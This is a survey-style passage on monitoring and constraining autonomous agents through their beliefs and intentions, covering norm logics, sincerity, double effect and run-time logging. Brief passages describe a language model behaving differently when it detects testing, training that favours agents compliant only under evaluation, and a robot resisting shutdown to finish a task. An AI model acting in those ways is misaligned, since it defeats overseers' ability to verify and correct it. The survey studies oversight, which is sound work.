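# Monitoring and Constraining Autonomous Agents Through Their Internal State

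## Why some norms require a view inside the agent

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Such agents bid in auctions and schedule deliveries, and now that language models can operate other software, they also write code and send email for their owners. A norm is a standard that people expect an agent's behaviour or reasoning to meet. Many norms concern only what the agent does, such as paying for goods it has ordered. Others concern what it believes, intends or reasons from, such as "do not assert what you believe to be false" and "do not intend what you believe to be impossible". Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show whether it followed either of these two norms.

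Most of the theory comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment. In *Monitoring norms* (2018), Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith brought together work from law, economics, psychology and computer science on how to tell whether an individual is adhering to a norm, a process they call norm monitoring. In software, a monitor is a procedure that takes a norm and a trace (the recorded sequence of an agent's states or events during a run) and reports compliance, violation or no verdict yet.

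### Preventing violations and punishing them

A designer who wants agents to comply can make violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave them possible and respond when a monitor detects one, which is called sanctioning. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) trace the distinction to earlier work by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and remark that a constraint nobody can break looks more like a law of physics than a norm. They give their own example of a bank, whose software can guarantee that an account never goes overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

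Some norms cannot be regimented, that is, made impossible to break. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, gives the example of returning library books within two weeks. Where a designer can choose between regimentation and penalties, the usual view is that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Rule-makers also work under uncertainty and make mistakes, and a mistaken rule that nobody can break is worse than one that people can break and take the penalty. The paper also describes an intermediate option, which is to let an action happen and undo it if the result is forbidden. For example, plain regimentation of a norm against throwing a six would have to ban throwing the die, but a system with a rollback can allow the throw and cancel it if a six comes up.

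Even full control over an agent's commands may not guarantee the outcome a norm requires. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes this point about buildings. A control system can refuse to execute a command that breaks a norm, but if the norm concerns a physical state, such as a room's temperature, that state can still drift outside the permitted range.

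Sanctioning avoids these problems but requires a reliable verdict. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete for a limited total reward, with the norms written into their prompts. Any agent can report another, and in the simplest version the system removes every reported agent, which then earns no further reward. The problem definition also assumes an oracle, a function that correctly labels each agent's transcript as a violation or not. This assumption skips the hardest part of enforcing a norm about what an agent believes, which is determining whether the agent violated it.

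### Four types of norm and two places to look

Dastani and his co-authors sort norms into four types, according to where they come from and who watches over them.

| Type | Origin | Who monitors | Typical sanction | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Design, legislation | Institutions and those they empower | Fines, administrative penalties | Public |
| Social | Culture, repeated interaction | Peers, society | Stigma, loss of reputation | Public |
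| Moral | Design, the individual's own justification | The individual's own mental processes | Loss of happiness or self-esteem | Private |
| Rational | Mental processes | The agent, or groups of agents | Varies | Public or private |

A traffic law is a legal norm. An unspoken understanding about how hard to work in a particular office is a social norm, and colleagues may criticise or shun those who do too much or too little. Moral norms need no authority or society to issue them, since individuals follow them for internal reasons such as deliberation or emotion. The survey includes the axioms of logic and the equilibria of games under rational norms. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

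The survey then divides the four kinds of norm by level. Legal and social norms get their meaning at the social level, and whoever monitors them works from outward behaviour and assumes no knowledge of the agent's internals. Moral and rational norms get their meaning at the personal level, where the "behaviour" to observe is the agent's deliberation. Deliberation eventually shows in the agent's actions but is not itself visible from outside, so the monitor needs at least some access to the agent's architecture and internal state. Without it, Dastani and colleagues write, "monitoring would be meaningless". They add that someone who can inspect the procedures that govern an agent's behaviour may also be able to control them, and can then regiment the norm.

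A norm's type is only a rough guide to whether monitoring it requires access to the agent's internal state. "Do not steal" is a moral norm about outward conduct, while a court trying a fraud case considers what the seller believed at the time. The norm's content is a better guide. If its condition mentions a belief, an intention or a reason, a monitor needs some source of evidence about it.

How easy that is depends on how the agent works. The classic design is the BDI architecture, named for beliefs, desires and intentions. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) defines beliefs as what the agent has learned from observation or from other agents, desires as the goals it would like to bring about, and intentions as the goals and plans it is currently working on. Programmers write these explicitly in dedicated languages such as 2APL and GOAL. The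 agent then runs a loop called the deliberation cycle, in which it updates its beliefs, generates options, selects a plan and acts. For example, a purchasing agent with the goal of buying 500 valves might receive a price list and add the prices to its beliefs. Its options might be to accept the quoted price or haggle. If it selects haggling, that becomes its intention, and it sends a first message to the seller. At every pass through the loop, a monitor can determine what the agent believes by searching the program's store of beliefs.

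A language model has no such store. Its internal state consists of its chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the text in which many models reason before they answer or act. Anyone can read it, but it may not fully reflect what produced the answer. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes its input. These do produce the answer, but they carry no labels, so researchers have to train small classifiers called probes to read particular properties from them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that research on norms in multi-agent systems assumes a cognitive mechanism that somebody designed, which is reasonable when the experimenter builds the agents, but that with language models, as with animals, the researcher may not know what the mechanism is. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a change in the norms too,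 from rigid rules in logic to principles in ordinary language, often a few sentences in the model's instructions.

### Two runs that look the same

Suppose the purchasing agent writes to the seller that a rival has offered 90. In run A, its belief store records that offer. In run B, the lowest rival offer in the store is 104, but the agent sends the message anyway because its plan for haggling calls for a low figure. The agent's messages and other actions are identical in both runs. The norm against lying forbids asserting what one believes false, so only run B violates it. A monitor that reads only the messages has the same input in both cases and must return the same verdict, so it either flags the honest message in run A or misses the lie in run B.

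More information about the outside world does not solve this problem. The seller could telephone the rival to check whether the statement was true, but whether the agent lied depends on what it believed. An agent that repeats a false rumour in good faith has not lied, whereas one that invents an offer of 90 has lied even if the rival happened to make that offer an hour earlier.

Designers of communication languages for agents ran into this difficulty in the 1990s when they tried to define standard message types. A typical rule was that an agent uses "inform" correctly only if it believes what it is saying. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that checking compliance with such a rule means verifying the sender's program, and that nobody at the time knew how to attribute beliefs of the required kind to programs in general. Wooldridge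 therefore replaced belief with knowledge. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true at every point where the agent's memory and position in its program are the same as they are now. This definition is exact for nearly any program, but applying it requires access to the program. It is also stricter than a requirement of honesty, since an agent can only know what is true and would therefore break the rule by passing on a false rumour in good faith.

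Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the general point in mathematical form. Let R be the set of all runs a system could produce. A norm N is a subset of R, namely the runs that comply. A monitor is a function m that assigns to each run r a set m(r), containing every run that might have taken place as far as the monitor can tell. For an ideal monitor, m(r) contains r and nothing else. The verdicts follow directly:

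- violation, if every run in m(r) lies outside N;
- compliance, if every run in m(r) lies inside N;
- "indifference", meaning no verdict, if m(r) contains runs of both sorts.

Suppose a complying run r and a violating run r′ look the same to the monitor, so that m(r) = m(r′). If the monitor never rules out the run that actually happened, the set m(r) contains both r and r′, and the verdict on each is indifference. A monitor can therefore decide a norm only if it can distinguish every complying run from every violating one. The converse holds when the monitor sorts all possible runs into groups whose members look alike. If each group contains only complying runs or only violating ones, the monitor judges every run correctly. Bulling and colleagues prove a precise version of this result for norms and monitors written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens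 next, always or eventually.

A monitor that fails this test may still be of some use. In one of their examples, the norm forbids ever entering a certain state, and the monitor observes only the system's first step. If that step leads into the forbidden state, the monitor correctly reports a violation. If it doesn't, the monitor cannot determine whether the system will comply, because the system might enter the state later.

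The same framework shows that a view inside the agent is not enough by itself. In two more runs of the example, C and D, the agent never mentions a rival. A monitor might have a log of the agent's messages, a log of its beliefs, or both.

| Run | Claims a rival offered 90 | Believes it | Message log only | Belief log only | Both logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No verdict | Compliance | Compliance |
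| B | Yes | No | No verdict | No verdict | Violation |
| C | No | Yes | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
| D | No | No | Compliance | No verdict | Compliance |

Neither log alone is enough to detect the lie. An agent that disbelieves the claim has done nothing wrong until it asserts the claim, so the belief log cannot distinguish B from D. Together, the two logs distinguish all four cases. The framework of Bulling et al. lets designers combine monitors in this way. The combined monitor keeps only the runs that none of its components rules out.

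Regimentation from outside has the same problem. A marketplace could filter the agent's messages, but the filter would have to block the claim in both runs or allow it in both, so it couldn't prevent the lie without also blocking an honest statement. A guard inside the agent could compare each outgoing claim with the belief store before sending it, and so block the claim in run B while allowing it in run A.

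*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for language models. If two hypotheses about what governs a model's behaviour predict the same test observations with the same probabilities, no rule based on those observations can tell which is right. This matters because a model might detect signs of being tested and behave differently without them. Santos-Grueiro stresses that behavioural tests can still catch violations, but that verifying what lies behind good behaviour would take information beyond inputs and outputs. The purchasing agent is in one way a harder case, because its actions need never differ between runs A and B, whereas a model that behaves well only under test will be caught if someone watches it for long enough elsewhere.

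*Norms at a Price* (2026) extends the worry to training, arguing that when developers instil norms by scoring behaviour, they favour agents that comply while being evaluated. For the most important prohibitions, it proposes regimentation, in which the agent's architecture removes the impermissible options. This suits prohibitions on acts, but to enforce a norm like the one against lying, the architecture would first have to distinguish lies from permissible statements, and in the example the two differ only in what the agent believes.

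### Why researchers treated agents as closed

The field spent decades watching agents from outside because most of the systems it set out to govern were open. Agents belonging to many different owners can enter and leave an open system, such as an electronic marketplace, at will. Noriega and colleagues describe the participants as possibly malicious or incompetent, with goals that may conflict and decision-making that is "beyond the control" of the system. They set aside personal norms, such as "never mislead my friends". The web is the extreme case because, as Kampik and colleagues note, its agents may come from different developers and no central control over them is possible.

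Criado Pacheco (2012) argues in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody can impose norms as beliefs or goals on the agents in an open system, because their internal states are inaccessible. The platform on which the agents meet has to implement the norms instead. The thesis also designs BDI agents that deliberate about norms, but its machinery for making other people's agents comply does not rely on access to their internal states.

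Others changed the norms to suit what a monitor could observe. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected to defining messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, because these "cannot be uniformly determined" for autonomous agents built in different ways. A popular alternative was the social commitment, a public obligation one agent has to another to ensure that some condition holds. For example, the purchasing agent's claim might commit it to producing the rival's written offer on request, which the seller can check. But this norm differs from the one against lying. An honest agent would break it if the rival had made the offer by telephone, and a lying agent could appear to keep it by producing a good forgery.

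The outside view remains common. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language-model agents acting as competing firms, refers back to electronic institutions. These specify who may send which message and when, independently of the agents' internals. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents reason about whether to obey, but the governing framework monitors only their observable behaviour.

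The seller cannot inspect the purchasing agent's belief store, but the firm that owns the agent can, and so could an auditor with the firm's permission. Yet in 2018 Dastani and his co-authors reported that, to the best of their knowledge, "little has been done" on monitoring the personal-level norms of artificial systems. Most of the monitors they found in multi-agent research observed agents from the outside, and several influential platforms had no working monitor at all. They also noted that if a norm is a property that an agent's execution must never violate, checking it closely resembles run-time verification, the established practice of testing a program against its requirements while it runs.

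## Rational and moral norms as conditions on beliefs, goals and intentions

"Be rational" and "be honest" are too vague for a run-time monitor to test. Researchers make such norms precise by writing them as formulas about what an agent believes, wants and intends at each moment of a run. In the formulas below, Bel p means that the agent believes p, Goal p that it has p as a goal, Int p that it intends p, and Says p that it asserts p. Poss p means that p comes about in at least one possible future. The symbol □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "now or later", and U means "until". The logical symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then".

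### Intending what one believes possible

Much of the work on rational norms for agents starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that an intention is more than a desire because it commits the agent to acting. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) explain that this commitment is useful because agents have limited time to think, so they settle some questions early and reason from the answers. Someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow no longer needs to look up train times. Intentions are useful in this way only if they are consistent with the agent's beliefs, lead the agent to work out how to achieve them, and persist over time.

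Consistency with belief is the easiest of these demands to formalise:

□(Int p → ¬Bel ¬Poss p)

One norm is that an agent must never intend something it believes is impossible. To check whether the purchasing agent complies, a monitor would go through the agent's intentions in each deliberation cycle and search its belief store for anything that rules one of them out.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, set a stronger condition, which amounts to □(Int p → Bel Poss p). Their agent must believe that it can achieve what it intends. The two conditions differ when the agent has no belief either way. An agent that intends to buy 500 valves but has no idea whether anyone sells them meets the weaker condition and fails the stronger one.

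Checking intentions one at a time is not enough, because the agent might believe that it can afford the valves and can afford a set of pumps, but not both. The norm therefore has to cover combinations:

□((Int p ∧ Int q) → ¬Bel ¬Poss(p ∧ q))

Bratman added, however, that a new intention may change the belief that seemed to rule it out. Suppose the purchasing agent believes the warehouse will be shut on Friday, but only because nobody has booked a delivery. Planning a Friday delivery is then reasonable, but a monitor that compares the new intention with the old belief will raise a false alarm.

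Means-end coherence requires an agent to intend the steps that it believes its goal needs. It can't require all of them at once, since people and agents begin with partial plans. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring and chooses the train much later. A workable formula needs a deadline:

□((Int p ∧ Bel Needs(p, m) ∧ Bel Due(m)) → Int m)

Whenever the agent intends p, believes that m is a necessary means to p, and believes that it must settle on m now, it intends m.

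"Necessary means" has to be a separate relation. If the formula applied to anything the agent expected to accompany p, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, would have to intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff built their logic to avoid this result, but the logic also makes every agent believe and intend all logical truths, a familiar defect of such logics that they acknowledge. No real program stores infinitely many beliefs, so whoever writes the monitor has to decide whether "believes p" means that p is stored or that p follows from what is stored.

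### When an agent may give up

Bratman's remaining demand is stability. An agent should not drop an intention for no reason, but it should not cling to a hopeless one either. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned this into a definition of intention itself. Meyer and colleagues give it in a slightly simplified form, with three steps:

- **Achievement goal:** AGoal p = Pref ◇p ∧ Bel ¬p. The agent prefers that p eventually hold and believes that it does not hold yet.
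- **Persistent goal:** PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ (AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel □¬p)). It keeps this goal until it believes either that p holds or that p never will.
- **Intention:** Int p = PGoal p ∧ Bel ◇∃a Happens(a, p). It also believes that some action of its own will bring p about.

Critics found the definition too strict in places. A student who comes home late without a key may plan to climb the wall. If another student then opens the door, the first should drop the plan, even though climbing is still possible. Cohen and Levesque's full definition allows for this with an extra escape condition but does not specify it. Other critics pointed out that an agent can intend a result that somebody else will produce. The purchasing agent intends the valves to arrive, but somebody else will deliver them.

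A more basic difficulty for a monitor is that this definition of intention includes persistence. If the purchasing agent abandons its plan after an hour for no reason, it never had an intention, so it has not broken a norm about intentions. The monitor also cannot tell from the agent's state at noon whether it intends anything, because that depends on what the agent does in the afternoon.

Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by treating intention as a basic state, like belief, and stating separately how long an intention should last. They model the future as a tree whose branches are the options open to the agent. A recorded run follows only one branch, and for such a run their three "commitment strategies" reduce to the formulas below.

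| Strategy | Formula | The agent may drop p once it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | □(Int p → (Int p U Bel p)) | believes it has achieved p |
| Single-minded | □(Int p → (Int p U (Bel p ∨ ¬Bel Poss p))) | believes it has achieved p, or no longer believes p possible |
| Open-minded | □(Int p → (Int p U (Bel p ∨ ¬Goal Poss p))) | believes it has achieved p, or no longer has p as a goal |

Suppose the purchasing agent learns that the valves have gone out of production. A blindly committed agent keeps trying to buy them, while a single-minded one may stop. If instead the firm cancels the project that needed the valves, the single-minded agent must keep trying, because it still believes it could buy them, and only the open-minded agent may stop. Rao and Georgeff also suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means once it has chosen them.

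All three formulas can be used to detect an agent that gives up too early, but not one that never gives up, because Rao and Georgeff's "until" also covers the case in which the releasing condition never arrives. They handle procrastination with a separate rule, □(Int p → ◇¬Int p), which requires the agent to drop every intention eventually. From this rule and blind commitment, they prove that the agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. This is an odd result, since the task may be impossible, in which case the belief is false. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, which they admit is difficult for real agents.

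Blind commitment also conflicts with consistency. When the purchasing agent learns that nobody makes the valves any more, blind commitment requires it to keep intending to buy them, but the consistency norm forbids that intention. If a designer adopts both norms, the agent can comply only by ignoring this information.

The formulas in these logics are mostly axioms, which hold for every agent the theory describes. An agent must be able to break a norm, so to use one of these formulas as a norm, the designer removes it from the axioms and tests it against the trace. Meyer and colleagues also describe a logic called KARO, which prevents violations instead of detecting them. A KARO agent keeps an agenda of actions it has committed to, and it cannot remove an action while it still intends to do it. This is regimentation applied to the agent's own deliberation. The designer also doesn't need a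 formula about an infinite future.

### Sincerity and the dispute over agent languages

The simplest moral norm to write down is sincerity:

□(Says p → Bel p)

The sincerity norm requires that an agent always believe what it asserts. The norm against lying, □¬(Says p ∧ Bel ¬p), is slightly weaker because it forbids only asserting what the agent believes is false. An agent that states a guess as fact, without believing it to be true or false, breaks the sincerity norm but does not lie.

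This is the rule for "inform" that designers of agent languages struggled with in the 1990s. Companies wanted agents from different makers to be able to talk to each other, and there were two competing standard languages, KQML and the language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Both came to be defined by the agents' mental states. FIPA had based its language on Arcol, which came from a system for conversation between a computer and its user, where the computer has one partner and every reason to be helpful. Arcol's rules also required the sender to believe that the recipient did not already know the information, so an agent could not properly close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price.

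A standard is of little use if nobody can check whether agents follow it. Wooldridge, who replaced belief with a notion of knowledge defined on program states, described how such a check would work. The verifier first represents each program as a graph, in which the nodes are positions in the code and the arrows are actions that change the program's memory. The verifier then uses the graphs of all the programs in the system to derive a set of formulas that hold in every possible run, and proves from these that the rules for each message type also hold. The rule for "inform" is that the sender must know the content. For "ask whether", the sender must not already know the answer. An agent that promises to do something before a certain event must know that it will do so.

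Wooldridge's example is an eight-line program that sets a variable x to 5 and skips a line that would have told another agent that x is not 5. It then promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, increases x, and makes the announcement when x reaches 7. The program conforms even though its code contains a false message, because no run reaches that line. Someone who only checked the code for suspicious statements would have wrongly concluded that it does not conform.

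The example is easy to verify because x is the program's own variable, and a program always knows, in Wooldridge's sense, the values of its own variables. The purchasing agent's claim about a rival's offer would be much harder. Whether the agent knows it depends on the rest of the system too, so the verifier would need a model of the rival. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, and the programming language MABLE later automated some checks of this kind.

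Singh thought the whole approach mistaken because communication is public and conventions determine what a message counts as. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they were thinking. Singh also made a more radical objection, that on current theories nobody could uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even with full knowledge of how it was built. For an agent written in a BDI language, the designers can partly answer this by stipulating that the agent believes whatever is in its belief store. But the stipulation is reliable only if the program actually uses the belief store. If the agent's plans took their figures from some other variable, the agent could lie without any sign of it in the belief store.

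Singh's alternative keeps part of the mental approach. It borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every statement makes three claims at once, and turns each into a public commitment. An agent that informs another of p is committed to p being true, to believing p, and to having reason to know p. The second commitment preserves the sincerity norm, but Singh concedes that it "cannot be used in open environments", because checking it would mean finding out what the agent believes. In practice, agents are judged mainly by the commitment to truth, which yields different results from the sincerity norm.

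| The statement is | The agent believes it | Sincerity norm | Commitment to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| True | No | Broken | Kept |
| False | Yes | Kept | Broken |
| False | No | Broken | Broken |

This lets anyone who sees the messages track who owes what to whom, and judge compliance without inspecting any agent's internal state. Honest mistakes count as breaches, but a seller who has relied on a false statement may not much care whether it was a mistake or a lie. Honest mistakes often count as breaches in commercial law too.

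A monitor that sees only the public record cannot check any norm whose condition is a mental state. It misses lies that happen to be true. It also cannot tell an insincere promise from a sincere one until the deadline passes, whereas a monitor that could read the agent's intentions might flag the promise when the agent made it, before anyone had relied on it. Consistency, means-end coherence and the commitment strategies cannot be monitored at all this way, because an agent can violate them without sending any message. Singh's formal language has symbols for belief and intention, so it can still express these norms, but the public record contains nothing to check them against.

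### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Intention matters even more in the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic theology that permits some harmful actions as long as the agent does not intend the harm. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. The doctrine permits diverting it to a side track, where it will kill one person, because that death is a side effect, but forbids pushing someone in front of the trolley to stop it, because this uses the person as a means.

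Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. Each effect of an action has a numerical utility, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its total utility, up to some time horizon, exceeds a fixed positive threshold;
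- the agent intends at least one good effect;
- the agent intends no bad effect, so that ¬Int b holds for every bad effect b;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one, so that ¬Means(b, g) holds for every bad effect b and good effect g.

They also informally add the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to automate.

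To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then tries to derive the good effect again. The death of the person on the side track is a side effect, because the diverted trolley would miss the two people even if no one were on that track. When someone is pushed, their death counts as a means, because nothing else would stop the trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran both scenarios, and their theorem prover permitted the diversion and rejected the push. Checking the conditions took just over a second in total, excluding the trolley simulation.

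The result is less informative about intention than it looks, because the condition on intending harm is met in both scenarios. They differ only in the last condition, which concerns causes and effects in the world. The program also derived the intentions without inspecting an agent. The researchers had written in an obligation to save the two people, and the program applied a rule that an agent intends what it believes it ought to do.

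Another example in the same paper does depend on intention, though the simulations did not cover it. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same options and utilities, but only the car without this intention complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a verifier needs access to the agent's intentions at all times, and to what it treats as forbidden. They call this a "gray box" requirement, since the verifier need not see everything else. They point out that asking the system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. Nor can the verifier infer intentions from the system's utilities, because an agent may value something highly without intending it, as most people value winning a million dollars but don't intend to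 win it.

The test for means is also open to dispute. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a framework called HERA, in which the designer lists the intended consequences of each action and the program tests causes by changing one fact at a time. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the push case, if the model treats being hit by the trolley and dying as separate events, switching off the death alone leaves the trolley stopped and the two people safe. Being hit is then a means but the death is not, so the verdict depends on whether the designer assigned being hit a negative utility. Deleting the whole person avoids this problem but is crude in other ways, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves call their definition "far from perfect".

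Most machine-learning systems have no explicit list of intentions, so an observer has to infer them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test: roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have accepted another action just as readily, provided that action guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The test also counts necessary steps as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

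This definition refers to the agent's own picture of the world. Ward and colleagues also give a version that an observer can apply from outside, by changing the environment and watching whether the agent changes its choice, and they use it on language models. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent changes its behaviour only to gain utility and is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would still make the best choice after such changes. Real systems often don't meet these conditions. For example, an agent might keep doing something out of habit after its original reason had gone, and the outside test would then misjudge its intention.

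Researchers have also used the same logic for virtue ethics and *akrasia*, which is giving in to temptation against one's own principles. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) mentions both uses and adds that this kind of logic needs new methods of automated proof.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Double effect rules out certain intentions, and some norms go further by prescribing a motive. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that norms in general do this. In his view, a norm is meant to make people act because they recognise it, and accidental conformity does not satisfy it. In one of his examples, an old man on a bus believes he has a right to a seat. The passenger in it does not acknowledge that right if she leaves the seat because the bus has reached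 her stop, because she pities him, or because he offers her two dollars.

As a formula, the demand might look like this:

□((Ought a ∧ Does a) → Because(a, Ought a))

A norm can require that whenever an agent does what it ought to do, it does so because it ought to. Lists of the agent's beliefs and intentions are not enough to check this, since an agent may know about a norm and act as it requires, but for some other reason. The monitor also needs a record of which goal led to which plan, which a BDI program can keep. If the purchasing agent pays an invoice on time, the monitor could check its log to see whether it adopted the payment plan to honour the contract or to avoid a late fee.

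Castelfranchi argues that an agent's motive for paying matters, even though the seller gets the money either way, because motives affect how likely people are to comply and how readily they do it. An agent that pays only to avoid the fee has no reason to pay once the fee is gone. He considers obeying out of respect for the norm ideal, and obeying for fear of a penalty second best. A sensible monitor would probably report the motive separately from whether the agent complied, so that an agent that pays on time for the wrong reason is not treated like one that does not pay.

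Castelfranchi holds that a rule is a norm only if agents can violate it. If the firm uses regimentation, through software that makes late payment impossible, the seller is better protected, but on his view the agent is no longer following a norm when it pays on time.

### Behavioural and cognitive properties

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis applies a similar distinction to autonomous systems in general. He separates behavioural properties, such as safety and performance, from cognitive properties, which concern what an agent knows and how it decides. Engineers can assess behavioural properties from inputs and outputs, but he argues that assessing cognitive properties requires either access to the agent's internal processes or justified inferences about them. He divides cognitive properties into normative properties, which concern whether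 decisions respect the applicable norms, and intent-directed properties, which concern how well the agent chooses and plans its goals.

His formula for dishonesty is says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p), which is the norm against lying again, stated as a violation. "Knows" here means only that the agent's knowledge base contains the statement, which may be false. He gives two more formulas for an agent that does something prohibited:

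- does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)): the agent does a and knows that it may not.
- does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a)): the agent does a and does not know that it may not.

A car that runs a red light could fit either description. It might have the rule in its knowledge base but give priority to arriving sooner, in which case it needs new priorities, or it might lack the rule and need new information. Sifakis uses this distinction to criticise much of the writing on AI ethics. When a Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry and the driver died, that was a safety failure, and in his view it is no evidence that the system made an ethical decision. He also insists that a machine's lack of knowledge does not excuse the people who built it.

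The claim that cognitive properties need internal evidence is more accurate for proving that a system has them than for disproving it. Sifakis holds that a rational agent should treat equivalent situations alike and that, if it can handle a hard case, it should also handle a comparable easier one. External tests can show that a system fails these conditions, as AI drivers did in simulations he cites, but no finite number of successes would show that it meets them. Sincerity is different because a single message may not reveal even a violation.

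The "justified inferences" half of his requirement is more flexible, and it may matter more for current systems. Sifakis recommends building agents around an explicit knowledge base, where a monitor could look up the terms of his formulas. He doubts that the BDI model can be applied unchanged to systems such as self-driving cars, which continually rebuild their picture of the road from sensor data and combine written rules with numerical estimates and learned representations. Part of that picture is encoded in neural networks, and whether neural networks have beliefs is disputed. Even a complete knowledge base would not guarantee good conduct, since an agent can represent a norm correctly and still decide to break it.

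## Checking an agent's mental states while it runs

A monitor checks a formula about beliefs and intentions against a record of what the agent believed and intended. Dastani and colleagues describe three stages of run-time verification: generating a monitor from the requirement, feeding it events from the running system, and analysing those events to reach a verdict. The alternative is to prove before deployment that every possible run complies. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that such a proof is not enough for agents that learn, since they may later form goals and plans that nobody foresaw. A run-time monitor can follow such an agent as it changes, but it checks only the current run, up to the present cycle.

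### Logging beliefs, goals and plans

The monitor needs to know about every change to the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. A programmer could add a logging command next to each line of code that makes such a change, but would have to find all those lines and repeat the work after every revision. Aspect-oriented programming is a way to write the logging code once, in a separate file, and have a tool attach it wherever it is needed. AspectJ does this for programs in Java. The method has three main concepts:

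- **Join point:** a moment in the program's execution where extra code can run, such as a call to a method or the assignment of a value to a variable.
- **Pointcut:** a rule that selects join points, such as "every call to the method that adds a belief".
- **Advice:** the code that runs at the selected points, such as "write the new belief and the cycle number to the log".

Advice can also block the change, in which case it regiments the norm instead of monitoring it.

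The pointcuts have to cover the interpreter, the software that runs the agent's program, so that the logger records what actually changed in the agent's mental state. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, point out that the agent's own program does not make all the changes. When an agent written in GOAL achieves a goal, the interpreter deletes that goal automatically. Logging code attached only to the agent's program would miss the deletion, and the monitor would still list the goal. A log of the agent's commands could also show changes that never happened, because a command to add a belief the agent already holds has no effect.

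Koeman and colleagues built such a logger for GOAL to support omniscient debugging, in which developers step backwards through a recorded run. They measured its overhead on four agents that control characters in the video game *Unreal Tournament*.

| What the logger records | Cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Observations and messages received | 3,266 | 8 MB |
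| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus positions in the program's code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The agent's complete state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording changes and code positions slowed the agents by about 10%. Earlier omniscient debuggers, for languages such as Java, slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 300. The agents' logger adds less overhead because it records only high-level decisions, and an agent revises its beliefs and goals far less often than an ordinary program changes its variables.

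Even a small delay might change what an agent does, so the researchers also tested whether logging affected behaviour. They used 126 systems that students had written to control robots in a simulated block-moving task, 84 with one agent and 42 with three. Across almost 23,000 runs, every failure that occurred without logging also occurred with it, and no new ones appeared. Reproducing all the known failures of a three-agent system took 11 runs on average, and around 300 in a few cases. Someone who reruns a system to investigate a reported violation may therefore not see it happen again, which is a reason to keep a log all the time.

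### From a norm to a verdict

Consider the norm "drop an intention in the cycle after you come to believe it impossible". With ◯ for "in the next cycle", it can be written as

□((Int p ∧ Bel ¬Poss p) → ◯¬Int p)

Unlike the consistency norm, this one gives the agent a cycle to respond to bad news.

The monitor is a finite-state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to what it observes. This norm needs three:

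- **Clear:** The agent has nothing to drop. If it intends p and believes p impossible, the monitor moves to Due. Otherwise it stays in Clear.
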